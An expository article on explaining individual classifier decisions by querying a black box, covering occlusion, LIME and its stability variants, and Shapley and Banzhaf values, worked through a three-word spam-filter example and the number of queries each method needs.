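# Black-box explanations of single classifications and the cost of sampling large input spaces

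## Explaining one decision by querying the classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a category. It might label a message as spam or not spam, a loan application as refused or approved, or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. Machine learning produced many of the classifiers now in use by fitting a large number of parameters to examples, so nobody wrote down the rules they follow. Some explanation methods can still be used without examining the program's internals. They run the classifier on many altered copies of one input, record the outputs, and infer which parts of the input produced the original decision.

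Such a method treats the classifier as a black box. It needs only enough access to run the classifier on chosen inputs, and it does not use the classifier's parameters or internal values. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) applies the term both to predictors whose internals the observer does not know and to predictors whose internals the observer could read but not understand. A neural network with published parameters therefore counts as a black box, as does a company's secret scoring formula. A query is one run of the classifier on one input. The computation an explanation requires is usually measured in queries, because running a large model takes up nearly all the computing time.

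The instance is the single input whose classification needs explaining. An explanation method divides it into components, such as the words of a message or the regions of a photograph, and keeps or removes each one as a whole. Components can differ from the quantities the classifier computes with. A text classifier may work on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), and an image classifier on three colour values per pixel. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) explains the classifications of both in units that a person can recognise, namely whole words for text and contiguous patches of similar pixels for images. A mask is a list with one digit per component, 1 if the component is kept and 0 if it is removed.

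Most models need a value for every feature, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing*, so a method that removes a feature has to put a replacement in its place. The replacement can be a blank for a word, grey or blurred pixels for a patch of an image, or a value drawn from other data. They sort 26 published methods by how each one removes components, which output of the model it examines, and how it condenses the results into an explanation. The choice of replacement also affects the number of queries. With a fixed replacement each mask takes one query, but a method that draws replacements from data usually averages over several draws, and each draw takes its own query.

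Explaining one decision is a smaller task than explaining a classifier. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines the two problems separately. Explaining the model means finding an understandable predictor that mimics the black box on all inputs, while explaining an outcome means giving the reasons for the decision on one instance without explaining the rest of the logic. The literature calls these global and local explanation. The local task looks easier because the boundary between "yes" and "no" may be simple near one input even if it is intricate across all of them, though nothing guarantees this. Local explanations also do not generalize well to other inputs. A flexible model can use the same feature in different ways depending on what else is in the input, so two correct explanations of two decisions may appear to contradict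 each other. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) lists this difficulty among the drawbacks of its own approach.

### Scores and labels

How much a query reveals depends on the classifier's output. Many classifiers return a score, often a probability for each category, which can change even when the input changes only slightly. Others return only a label. In *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (2020), a loan applicant receives a 1 for rejection, which doesn't show how close the application came to approval. A 0/1 label provides at most one bit of information per query, and all changes that leave the input on the same side of the threshold produce the same label.

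Scores and decisions also need different explanations. Suppose a filter marks messages as spam when they score above 0.5. If removing a word lowers a message's score from 0.95 to 0.60, the message is still marked as spam. If another message scores 0.52, removing a word that lowers the score by only 0.04 changes the decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) gives two objections to explaining decisions by importance weights, one of which is that a feature can have a large weight for the model's prediction without affecting the system's decision.

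### Why accept the restriction to queries

When a classifier's internals are available, a method that only queries it discards information, most obviously the gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each input value). Restricting a method to queries therefore needs a defence, and advocates have offered several.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) point out in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* that most kinds of model have their own explanation method, so a user who replaces a model with a better one of another kind must also replace the explanation method and learn to read the new output. The user can keep a method that only needs to query the model. Ribeiro and colleagues add that such a method lets a designer choose the most accurate model available instead of the most readable one, and compare competing models in the same way. In one such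 comparison, from their paper on trust, two classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The one with the higher accuracy on the validation data was actually much worse, which became easy to see once Ribeiro and colleagues displayed the words that each classifier relied on.

Other systems are accessible to outsiders only through an interface, or have owners who keep the workings secret. The survey by Guidotti and colleagues cites COMPAS, a proprietary score of an offender's risk of reoffending. Their paper on rule-based explanations mentions a decision system that combines learned models, legacy software and hand-coded expert rules. Even the owner of such a system may have no single set of parameters to inspect.

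Guidotti and colleagues assume that one can query the system as often as necessary, and they have in mind a court case or a company that stress-tests its own product. But a rejected borrower can rarely submit ten thousand altered applications, and someone who has only a fixed file of past decisions cannot query the system at all.

The approach is also unsuitable in some settings. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that law or ethics may demand an exact explanation, in which case using a black box may be unacceptable or even illegal, and that a readable model built on a few carefully chosen features is sometimes just as accurate. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) point out in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* that run time grows with the complexity of the model and the number of features, and that the explanation varies with the inputs sampled.

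### Three words

A toy case lets us check what a method gets right. A message contains the words *free*, *prize* and *lottery*. The classifier outputs 1, for spam, if *lottery* is present or if *free* and *prize* are both present, and 0 otherwise. The three words are the components, the replacement is a blank, and the rest of the message stays fixed. With three components, there are eight possible masks.

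| free | prize | lottery | Words kept | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | free, prize, lottery | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | prize, lottery | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | free, lottery | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | free, prize | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | lottery | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | prize | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | free | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

The decision has two sufficient reasons, *lottery* alone and the pair *free* and *prize*. A reasonable explanation would give all three words some part in the decision, and *lottery* the largest. The person asking for the explanation sees only the rows they query, not the rule or the full table.

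### Removing one component at a time

The oldest approach is to remove each component in turn, put it back, and note how far the output moved. Štrumbelj and Kononenko knew of two earlier methods that worked for any classifier, both from 2008, one by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko and the other by Lemaire and colleagues. In both, the contribution of a feature value is the original prediction minus the average prediction when that one value varies and the others stay fixed. With a fixed replacement no averaging is necessary, and the contribution of component *i* is just

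f(instance) − f(instance without component *i*).

For *d* components this takes *d* + 1 queries: one for the intact instance and one for each removal.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did the same with images, using a technique now known as occlusion. They slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded an image-recognition network's output at each position. With a picture of a Pomeranian, the probability of the correct class dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. They also mapped the most probable label at each position, which is what a label-only interface would have returned. That map is much cruder, with "pomeranian" almost everywhere and "tennis ball" where the square hid the face but not the ball in the picture. For a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to lettering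 on the bodywork, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. Looking at that feature alone would have missed the wheel's importance.

The number of queries occlusion needs depends on how far the square moves at each step. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2016 survey of such techniques, describes moving it by a fixed step from left to right and top to bottom. On an image 224 pixels wide and high, a 32-pixel square with a step of 16 has 13 × 13 = 169 positions, which takes 170 queries including one for the original image. Halving the step raises the count to 626. The method is appealing largely because it needs so few queries.

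The method fails completely on the three-word message. The four queries are the top four rows of the table, and all of them return 1. Removing *free* or *prize* doesn't change the output because *lottery* alone is enough, and removing *lottery* doesn't change it because *free* and *prize* together are enough. Each difference is 1 − 1 = 0, so each word gets a contribution of zero. A classifier that marks every message as spam would have returned the same four outputs.

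Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate the fault with an even smaller case. Someone who knows logic can tell that "1 OR 1" equals 1 even if either value is hidden, so hiding one value at a time makes both look irrelevant. They call the approach myopic. Covert and colleagues trace the idea of removal to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where a circumstance is present with an otherwise identical case where it is absent. That comparison has always had trouble with events that have two causes, each sufficient on its own. The zeros correctly show that the decision would not change if one word alone disappeared, but it is a mistake to read them as a measure of what that word contributed.

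The opposite error also occurs. If the message contains only *free* and *prize*, removing either one changes the output from 1 to 0, so each word gets a contribution of 1. The contributions add up to 2, although the output changed by only 1. Starting from the empty message and adding single words does not help much either, because *lottery* gets 1 while *free* and *prize* get 0, which misses the pair's joint effect.

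The method sometimes works if the classifier also returns a score. A filter might award 2 points for *lottery* and 1 each for *free* and *prize*, and label a message spam at 2 points or more. Its labels match the table exactly. The full message scores 4 points, and removing *lottery* lowers the score by 2, while removing either of the other words lowers it by 1. Four queries therefore give a sensible explanation. Another filter might compute the points for *lottery* and the points for *free* plus *prize* separately and keep only the larger total. Its labels also match the table, but the full message scores 2 points, and removing any single word leaves that score unchanged. Someone who has access only to the interface cannot know beforehand which of these filters it uses.

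### How many masks there are

The remedy is to vary several components at once. Removing *lottery* and *free* together leaves only *prize*, and the output falls to 0; removing *lottery* and *prize* has the same effect. Trying every pair is feasible, since 100 components form 4,950 pairs, but it is only a partial fix. If a message has three separate sufficient reasons, removing any two words won't change the output, and if it has four, removing any three won't. The number of reasons is part of what the explanation is meant to find, so we don't know in advance how many words to remove together.

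Trying everything means 2^*d* masks, because each component is either in or out.

| Components (*d*) | One at a time (*d* + 1) | All masks (2^*d*) | Time for all masks at 1,000 queries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 milliseconds |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 50 | 51 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 36,000 years |
| 100 | 101 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^19 years |

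A short paragraph of 100 words has 2^100 masks. If one assumes nothing about the classifier, learning every label requires querying every mask, because the classifier could give either label to an unqueried one. For the three-word message, removing one word at a time takes four queries and leaves four masks unqueried, so 2^4 = 16 different tables of labels fit the results. Practical methods therefore query a fraction of the masks and assume some regularity in the others. LIME, for instance, fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs on a random sample of masks, while methods based on the Shapley value estimate a component's average effect over the orders in which one could add the components.

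The space of masks is large, but it is tiny compared with the space of raw inputs, which is everything the classifier would accept. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 words, but only about 10^30 masks of any one of them. The network that Zeiler and Fergus examined takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. If each value has 256 levels, there are roughly 10^362,500 possible images, but a photograph cut into 20 regions has only about a million masks, the same number as a message of 20 words. The number of masks depends only on how finely one divides the instance, so the person who wants the explanation has some control over how much querying it requires.

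Masking provides no information about inputs that no mask can produce. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. The tone is in every patch, so keeping some patches and greying out others will not explain the label. Likewise, testing all eight masked versions of the three-word message cannot show whether the filter would also have reacted to *jackpot*, which is not in the message.

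## Fitting a simple model around one input: LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) assumes that near the instance, the classifier's output is roughly a sum of separate contributions from the components that are present. If that is true, a few thousand queries can stand in for all 2^*d*. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the method in 2016, and its procedure has six steps:

1. Divide the instance into *d* components and choose their replacements.
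2. Draw *N* masks at random.
3. Build the perturbed input for each mask and query the classifier on it.
4. Give each mask a weight that shrinks as the perturbed input gets further from the instance.
5. Select at most *K* components.
6. Fit a weighted sum of those *K* components to the recorded outputs, and present its coefficients as the explanation.

The fitted sum is the local surrogate. Formally, LIME looks for

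ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

Here x is the instance, f is the classifier's score for the category in question, and G is the set of simple models the user is willing to read. L measures how badly a candidate g reproduces f near x, and Ω penalises g for being complicated. The misfit is a weighted sum of squared errors over the sampled masks,

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²,

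where z′ is a mask and z is the perturbed input built from it. The weights come from an exponential kernel,

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

in which D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. A perturbed input at distance σ counts for 0.37 of what the intact instance counts for, and one at twice that distance for 0.02.

The penalty Ω is zero for a model with at most *K* components and infinite for any other. Finding the best *K* components exactly would mean trying every subset of that size, so LIME uses the Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the sum of the absolute weights. When the Lasso penalty is high enough, every weight is zero. As it is lowered, components enter the model one by one, starting with the one most correlated with the output. LIME stops when *K* components have entered, then refits their weights by weighted least squares without the Lasso penalty.

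In the 2016 paper, LIME first draws the number of components to keep and then draws which ones. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the released image version, which removes each region independently with probability one half and draws 1,000 masks by default. With 100 regions, nearly all of these masks remove between 35 and 65 of them, so the "local" sample consists of photographs that are about half missing. That version also replaces the Lasso with ridge regression, which shrinks all the weights a little instead of setting some to zero.

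An explanation takes *N* queries, and nothing in the algorithm ties *N* to *d*. The user picks it.

### The three words again

For the message containing *free*, *prize* and *lottery*, we can use all eight masks, weight them equally and set *K* to 3. Each word is then present in half the masks, independently of the other two, and its coefficient is simply the average output with the word minus the average output without it. With *lottery* the output is always 1, and without it the output is 1 in one row out of four, so *lottery* gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. *Free* gets 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, as does *prize*, and the intercept is 0. (The same three numbers are the words' Banzhaf values.)

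| Words kept | Classifier | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| free, prize, lottery | 1 | 1.25 |
| prize, lottery | 1 | 1.00 |
| free, lottery | 1 | 1.00 |
| free, prize | 1 | 0.50 |
| lottery | 1 | 0.75 |
| prize | 0 | 0.25 |
| free | 0 | 0.25 |
| none | 0 | 0.00 |

This is a clear improvement on removing one word at a time, which gave all three words zero. Every word now gets some weight, and *lottery* gets the most. But the surrogate is wrong about the message it is meant to explain, predicting 1.25 where the classifier gives 1. The surrogate is a sum, so it still adds 0.25 for each of the other two words when *lottery* is present, even though they no longer change the classifier's output. It also splits the joint effect of *free* and *prize* between them, so without *lottery* it gives the pair only half of what the classifier does.

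Because of this misfit, a word's weight may not equal the change in score from deleting that word alone. *Lottery* has a weight of 0.75, but deleting it leaves the classifier's output at 1. The weight is an average over all the masks, and most of them remove at least one other word too. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the surrogate fits the sampled masks and showing the user that figure. Here the surrogate accounts for 73% of the variation in the outputs, which is a respectable fit, although its output for the instance itself is wrong.

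Setting *K* to 2 causes a different problem, because *lottery* enters first and *free* and *prize* then tie exactly for the second place. If the masks are sampled at random, which of the two words appears in the explanation depends on the sample.

### The original experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on classifiers whose reasons they already knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on two collections of 2,000 product reviews, one of books and one of DVDs, and limited each classifier to at most ten features for any instance. LIME, with 15,000 samples and *K* = 10, recovered more than 90% of the features that the classifiers used. A greedy method that removed words one at a time did substantially worse on the decision trees, because changing a single feature often didn't change the prediction. The test somewhat favored LIME, because logistic regression is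 close to the weighted sum that LIME assumes, and recall measures only whether the right words turn up, not whether their weights are right.

In the next experiment, simulated users had to judge from the explanation alone whether a prediction was trustworthy. The experimenters labeled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and labeled a prediction untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. On F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall, LIME scored between 92 and 97 across four kinds of classifier and both datasets, while the greedy method scored between 45 and 58.

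The tests with people used the newsgroup classifiers for "Christianity" and "Atheism". One was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts but only 57.3% accurate on a fresh collection of 1,638 web pages on the same subjects. The other, trained after someone had removed by hand many features that would not generalise, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 100 in each condition, saw explanations of up to six words for six documents and judged which classifier would do better in the real world. They were good at this with both LIME and greedy explanations, but better with LIME. In a second experiment, workers with no training in machine learning marked words for deletion. Ten people each cleaned one classifier, five new people worked on each result, and a third round brought the total to 250 classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, and the cleaned classifiers did better on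 the web pages.

These results are good evidence that LIME can expose a gross fault in a classifier. One explanation featured the word "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. A fault like that affects many documents, so the user does not need any single explanation to be very accurate. Someone who wants to know the fourth most important reason for one refused loan needs a much more accurate explanation.

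The published timings for LIME date from 2016 and are now outdated. With 5,000 samples, LIME took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest with 1,000 trees. It took about 10 minutes to explain one image classification by Google's Inception network.

### What the weights converge to

LIME draws its masks at random, so its weights are estimates of the weights that unlimited samples would give. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) works out those weights for tables of numerical features. The tabular version of LIME divides each feature's values into ranges, four by default, and a component is "present" in a sample if the sampled value falls in the same range as the instance's value.

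If the black box is itself a linear function, the limit is reassuring at first. The weights are proportional to the function's slopes, and features that the function ignores get zero. But the constant of proportionality differs from feature to feature and depends on the kernel width. For a linear function with slope *a* in some feature, their formula amounts to

weight = *a* × (average value inside the instance's range − average value outside it),

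with both averages taken over the kernel-weighted samples. If the two averages happen to coincide, the weight is zero, however large *a* is.

Garreau and von Luxburg showed this on the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that have no effect. The two active features matter equally, but at a kernel width of 1, LIME gave them weights of about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the second feature dropped out of the explanation, while the first kept a nonzero weight.

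The same formula allows a weight to change sign. Suppose a feature follows a standard normal distribution and raises the output, and the instance's value is 0.5, in the range from 0 to 0.67. Under a narrow kernel, the samples that matter lie close to 0.5. Those inside the range average a little less than 0.5, because the range extends further below 0.5 than above it, while most of those outside lie above 0.67. Being in the range therefore goes with a lower output, and the weight is negative. Under a wide kernel, the samples outside the range come from the whole distribution and average less than those inside, so the weight is positive. The sign changes at a width of about 0.69. Both signs are calculated correctly, because the two widths compare the instance with different alternatives, but a user who sees only "this feature counted against you" cannot know this.

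That analysis measures distance on the raw feature values, whereas the released code only counts how many features have left their range. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analysed the released version and found that weights can cancel out there too. It also showed that the explanation depends only on which ranges the instance falls in, so it does not change while a value moves within its range but can change completely when the value crosses a boundary.

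For masks that switch image regions on and off, Garreau and Mardaoui found a simple limit when the kernel is very wide. The weight of region *j* is

2 × (average output when *j* is kept − average output overall).

The three-word filter outputs 1 for five masks out of eight, so this gives *lottery* a weight of 2 × (1 − 0.625) = 0.75, as before. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) also derives a closed-form limit for texts. If a detector fires only when *p* regions are all present, the image formula gives each of them a weight of roughly 1/2^(*p*−1). With ten regions that is 0.002 each, even though hiding any one of them would stop the detector from firing.

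A narrower kernel also changes the weights of the three words. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) showed in *GLIME* that if the squared distance is the number of removed components, then weighting random masks by the kernel is equivalent to keeping each component independently with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and weighting all masks equally. For the spam filter, the weight of *lottery* is then 1 − *p*², and the other two words each have weight *p*(1 − *p*).

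| Kernel width σ | Weight of *lottery* | Weight of *free* and of *prize* | Surrogate's output for the full message |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.018 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000001 | 1.00 |

As the kernel narrows, the surrogate becomes more accurate on the message but less useful as an explanation. In the last row it is practically the constant 1, the same result as removing one word at a time. Accuracy at the instance is therefore a poor guide to choosing the kernel width. According to Garreau and von Luxburg, finding a well-founded rule was still an open problem.

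### Variation between runs

More samples won't fix these problems, because they would remain even with infinitely many samples. Finite sampling adds a separate problem, because two runs on the same instance with the same settings can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the kernel weights made LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise", but it has looked less robust in later measurements.

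In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction of a 500-tree random forest that classified breast tumours from 30 features. Each run drew 1,000 samples and reported the top five features. Only three features appeared every time. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement between runs with the Jaccard index, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical lists and 0.67 for two lists of five that share four features. The average was 0.59 for the top five. It was 0.61 for the top feature alone, because the leading two kept changing places.

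A harder case was a recurrent neural network that predicted sepsis from 24 hours of hospital records with 25 measurements an hour. The input has 600 components, so 1,000 samples are hardly more than the number of weights to estimate. For two patients, the average index was between 0.17 and 0.37, depending on the patient and the length of the list.

Explanations of images can be just as unstable. Tan and colleagues show a photograph for which two random seeds gave explanations with an index below 0.4, even with 16,384 samples each. They attribute this to the kernel. In their formulation, with a width of 0.25 and 20 regions, a mask that removes half the regions has a weight of about 10^−70, and one that removes a single region has a weight of about 10^−7. A random mask removes at most one region about twice in 100,000 draws, so a run of 16,384 would probably contain no such mask. The total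 weight of the data is then so small that the regression's penalty on large coefficients dominates and pulls them all towards zero.

Whether the weights vanish depends on the distance used, though. According to Garreau and Mardaoui, the released image code uses the cosine distance, which gives a mask that removes half the regions a weight of about 0.5. So vanishing weights can't be the general explanation for unstable image results.

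In GLIME, Tan and colleagues propose drawing masks from the kernel itself, so that every sample counts equally. This removes the wasted samples, but with 20 regions and a width of 0.25, only about two draws in a million change the image at all. The explanation is then very stable but contains almost no information, because nearly every query is the same. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) tested GLIME and plain LIME on six datasets in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*. GLIME was less repeatable on five of them and much more repeatable on the sixth, ImageNet photographs (0.92 against 0.70).

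### Choosing how many queries to make, and which

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, S-LIME, keeps LIME's procedure but uses a statistical test to set the sample size. Each time the Lasso is about to add a component, S-LIME uses the central limit theorem to estimate whether a fresh sample would put the two leading candidates in the same order. If the lead is large enough, S-LIME adds the leading candidate. If not, it uses the test to estimate how many samples would be enough and starts again with that many. For example, if 1,000 samples give a p-value of 0.2 and the user wants 0.05, S-LIME starts again with about 3,800 samples.

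On the breast cancer forest, this raised the index to 1.0 for the first four positions and 0.85 for the fifth. On the sepsis network, the index ranged from 0.78 to 1.0, with a limit of 100,000 samples where plain LIME had used 1,000. The limit is necessary because some features, such as *free* and *prize*, are exactly tied, and a test of their order would never stop sampling. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a linear model with a few features may not suit a recurrent network at all.

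Bayesian versions of LIME report the uncertainty instead of trying to remove it. BayesLIME, published by Slack and colleagues in 2021, puts a probability distribution over the surrogate's weights and updates it after each batch of queries, so every weight comes with an interval. A narrow interval means that the queries have estimated the surrogate's weight precisely, but a weighted sum may still describe the classifier poorly. BayesLIME also chooses its queries, favouring perturbed inputs for which its current prediction is most uncertain.

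Chugh and colleagues refine that choice. Their method, EAGLE, starts with 10 random queries and then repeatedly picks the best 10 from a pool of 1,000 candidates. The score of a candidate **z** is

π(**z**) · **z**ᵀV**z**,

where V is the current covariance matrix of the weights. The second factor is large when **z** combines components whose weights are still uncertain, and the kernel π keeps the search near the instance, which BayesLIME's rule does not do. They show that under the Bayesian linear model, picking the highest score is the same as picking the query with the largest expected gain in information about the weights.

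They also prove a bound. With probability 1 − δ, the estimated weights are within ε of the true ones after a number of queries of order

(*d* + log(1/δ)) / (κε²),

which they describe as growing linearly with *d*. The bound assumes that the classifier's output really is a weighted sum of the components plus Gaussian noise. It further assumes that no input vector is longer than 1, and that every direction in the space of weights receives information at a rate of at least κ per query. Chugh and colleagues suppose this last condition and do not derive it from their selection rule. Together, the two conditions on the inputs mean that κ can't exceed 1/*d*, since *t* queries supply at most *t* units of information to share among *d* directions. Taken literally, then, the bound contains a second factor of *d*. For masks of zeros and ones the extra factor cancels, because one must shrink the masks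 by √*d* to satisfy the length condition and the weights grow by √*d* in return.

The most problematic assumption is that the classifier is truly linear. The spam filter is not, and presumably neither is any network that needs explaining. A nonlinear classifier has no true weights for the estimates to approach. The fitted weights depend on the mix of masks queried, as the table of kernel widths shows, and EAGLE's rule for choosing queries changes that mix. EAGLE may therefore consistently converge on different weights from LIME's.

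In the experiments, each method had 500 queries per explanation. EAGLE's average index for the top five features was between 0.78 and 0.86 across the six datasets, compared with 0.65 to 0.77 for LIME. EAGLE ranked second on ImageNet and COMPAS. It needed 310 to 390 queries to reduce the uncertainty about the weights as far as BayesLIME did with 500. But choosing queries takes time. On COMPAS, where the black box was a small random forest, an explanation took 8.2 seconds with EAGLE, 14.6 with BayesLIME and 0.11 with LIME. Plain LIME could have made tens of thousands of queries in EAGLE's 8 seconds, and the paper doesn't compare the methods at equal running time. Choosing queries carefully makes the most sense when each one is slow or costs money.

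### Surrogates that bend

Even with stability tests and better-chosen queries, the surrogate is still a weighted sum. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) replace it with a spline model built from hinge functions, which are zero up to some value of a feature and then rise in a straight line. Adding hinges gives a curve made of straight pieces, and multiplying hinges for different features captures interactions. The method samples directly from a ball around the instance instead of sampling widely and weighting the samples afterwards.

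They tested the method on five tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features, three kinds of classifier and six kernel widths. Its average error was 32% lower than that of LEMON, an earlier method that samples from the same kind of ball and fits a linear model. It was 65% lower than LIME's, but LEMON's error was already 47% lower than LIME's, so most of the improvement over LIME came from the sampling, not the splines. The test points also came from the same ball as the two newer methods' training samples, which puts LIME at a disadvantage.

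The user pays for the better fit in readability. Shrestha and colleagues condense the spline model into one contribution per feature by combining the coefficients of all the hinges that involve it, so much of what the curve has captured does not reach the reader. For masks, hinges on single components wouldn't help anyway. A component that is either present or absent has only two values, and a straight line already fits any two points. Only products of components can correct the 1.25, and for the spam filter the exact formula is

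*lottery* + *free* × *prize* − *free* × *prize* × *lottery*,

with each word standing for its digit in the mask.

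## Dividing the score among components: Shapley and Banzhaf values

LIME's three weights for the spam filter add up to 1.25, but the output rises only from 0 to 1 when the words are restored. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, divides the proceeds of a joint effort among players so that their shares always add up to the total. Lloyd Shapley published it in the early 1950s, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko used it in 2010 to explain classifications, treating the components as players.

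The rule starts from a value function v. For any subset S of the components, v(S) is the classifier's output when only S is kept and replacements fill the other places. The methods in this section work with any choice of replacement. Adding component *i* to S changes the output by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Removing one component at a time measures this change for a single S, the one that contains everything else. The Shapley value averages it over every S that lacks *i*:

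φ_i = (1/*d*) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(*d* − 1, |S|).

Here C(*d* − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of the other *d* − 1 components that have the same size as S. The formula therefore averages the change from adding *i* within each subset size, then across the *d* sizes from 0 to *d* − 1. Adding the components in random order and averaging the change when *i* is added gives the same value, because any number of the other components is equally likely to precede *i*.

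The Banzhaf value drops the sorting by size and counts every subset equally:

β_i = (1/2^(*d*−1)) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The Shapley value is the only rule with four properties, as Musco and Witter (2024) recount in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*:

- Null player: a component that never changes the output, whatever else is present, gets 0.
- Symmetry: two components that make the same difference to every subset get the same value.
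- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each component's value is the sum of its values under the two.
- Efficiency: the values add up to v(all) − v(none).

The Banzhaf value has the first three properties but lacks efficiency. It instead satisfies 2-efficiency, which means that if two components merge into one, the merged component's value is the sum of the two original values (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025, *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*).

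### The three words

With three words there are six orders, and in each of them exactly one word turns the output from 0 to 1.

| Order of arrival | Word that changes the output |
|---|---|
| free, prize, lottery | prize |
| free, lottery, prize | lottery |
| prize, free, lottery | free |
| prize, lottery, free | lottery |
| lottery, free, prize | lottery |
| lottery, prize, free | lottery |

Adding *lottery* changes the output in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. *Free* and *prize* get 1/6 each, and the three values add up to 1. For the Banzhaf value, *lottery* changes the output when added to nothing, to *free* or to *prize*, but not when added to both, so it gets 3/4. *Free* changes the output only when *prize* is present and *lottery* is absent, which is one case in four, so it gets 1/4. *Prize* also gets 1/4, by symmetry. The three Banzhaf values add up to 5/4.

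The difference follows from the filter's exact formula, *lottery* + *free* × *prize* − *free* × *prize* × *lottery*. A product of *k* words affects the score only when all *k* are present. If words are added in random order, each of the *k* is equally likely to come last, so each word's Shapley value includes 1/*k* of the product's coefficient, and these shares add up to the whole coefficient. Each word's Banzhaf value includes 1/2^(*k*−1) of the coefficient, because that is the probability that a random subset of the other words contains the remaining *k* − 1. For the pair, both shares are 1/2. For the triple, whose coefficient is −1, each word loses 1/3 under the Shapley value but only 1/4 under the Banzhaf value, so the Banzhaf total is 1/4 too high.

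The gap widens quickly for larger groups. If a detector fires only when ten image regions are all present, each region has a Shapley value of 0.1 and a Banzhaf value of about 0.002. LIME approaches the same Banzhaf value when its kernel is very wide.

Shapley values, however, depend more awkwardly on how one divides the input. Merging *free* and *prize* into a single component raises their combined Shapley value from 1/3 to 1/2, but leaves their combined Banzhaf value at 1/2.

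### Sampling orders

Both formulas involve all 2^*d* subsets, so the values have to be estimated for anything longer than a short sentence. The most direct method follows the definition. To estimate the value of component *i*, it draws a random order of the components, queries the classifier with those that come before *i*, queries it again with *i* added, and records the difference. Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimated contributions this way in papers published in 2010 and 2014. Each sample takes two queries and improves the estimate for only one component.

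Castro, Gómez and Tejada had published a version that needs fewer queries in 2009, now usually called permutation sampling. For each order, it adds the components one at a time, from the empty input to the full one, and records the difference each makes to the score. The empty and full inputs are the same in every order, so each order after the first takes *d* − 1 queries. The differences along one order always add up to v(all) − v(none), so the estimates satisfy efficiency even after one order.

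The error of permutation sampling shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders sampled. With 100 components, sampling 100 orders takes 9,902 queries. If a component changes a 0/1 output in half of all orders, the standard error of its estimate is then 0.05, which is five times the average Shapley value if the values sum to 1. Permutation sampling also uses queries inefficiently, because each output enters the estimates of at most two components, the one just added and the next one.

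### Shapley values as a regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses every query for every component. It relies on a result that Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988: Shapley values are the solution of a regression. Take all masks except the empty and the full one, and give a mask that keeps *s* of the *d* components the weight

w(s) = 1 / (C(*d*, *s*) · *s* · (*d* − *s*)).

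The Shapley values are the coefficients φ that minimise the weighted squared difference between v(S) − v(none) and the sum of φ_i over the components in S, while adding up to v(all) − v(none). This holds exactly, however far the classifier is from a weighted sum.

This is LIME's surrogate with a particular kernel and one added constraint, that the surrogate must match the classifier on the full and the empty message. For three components the six weights are equal, so only the constraint changes the best coefficients, from 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 to 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The surrogate is now correct for the message itself, but for *free* and *prize* without *lottery* it predicts 1/3 where the classifier outputs 1.

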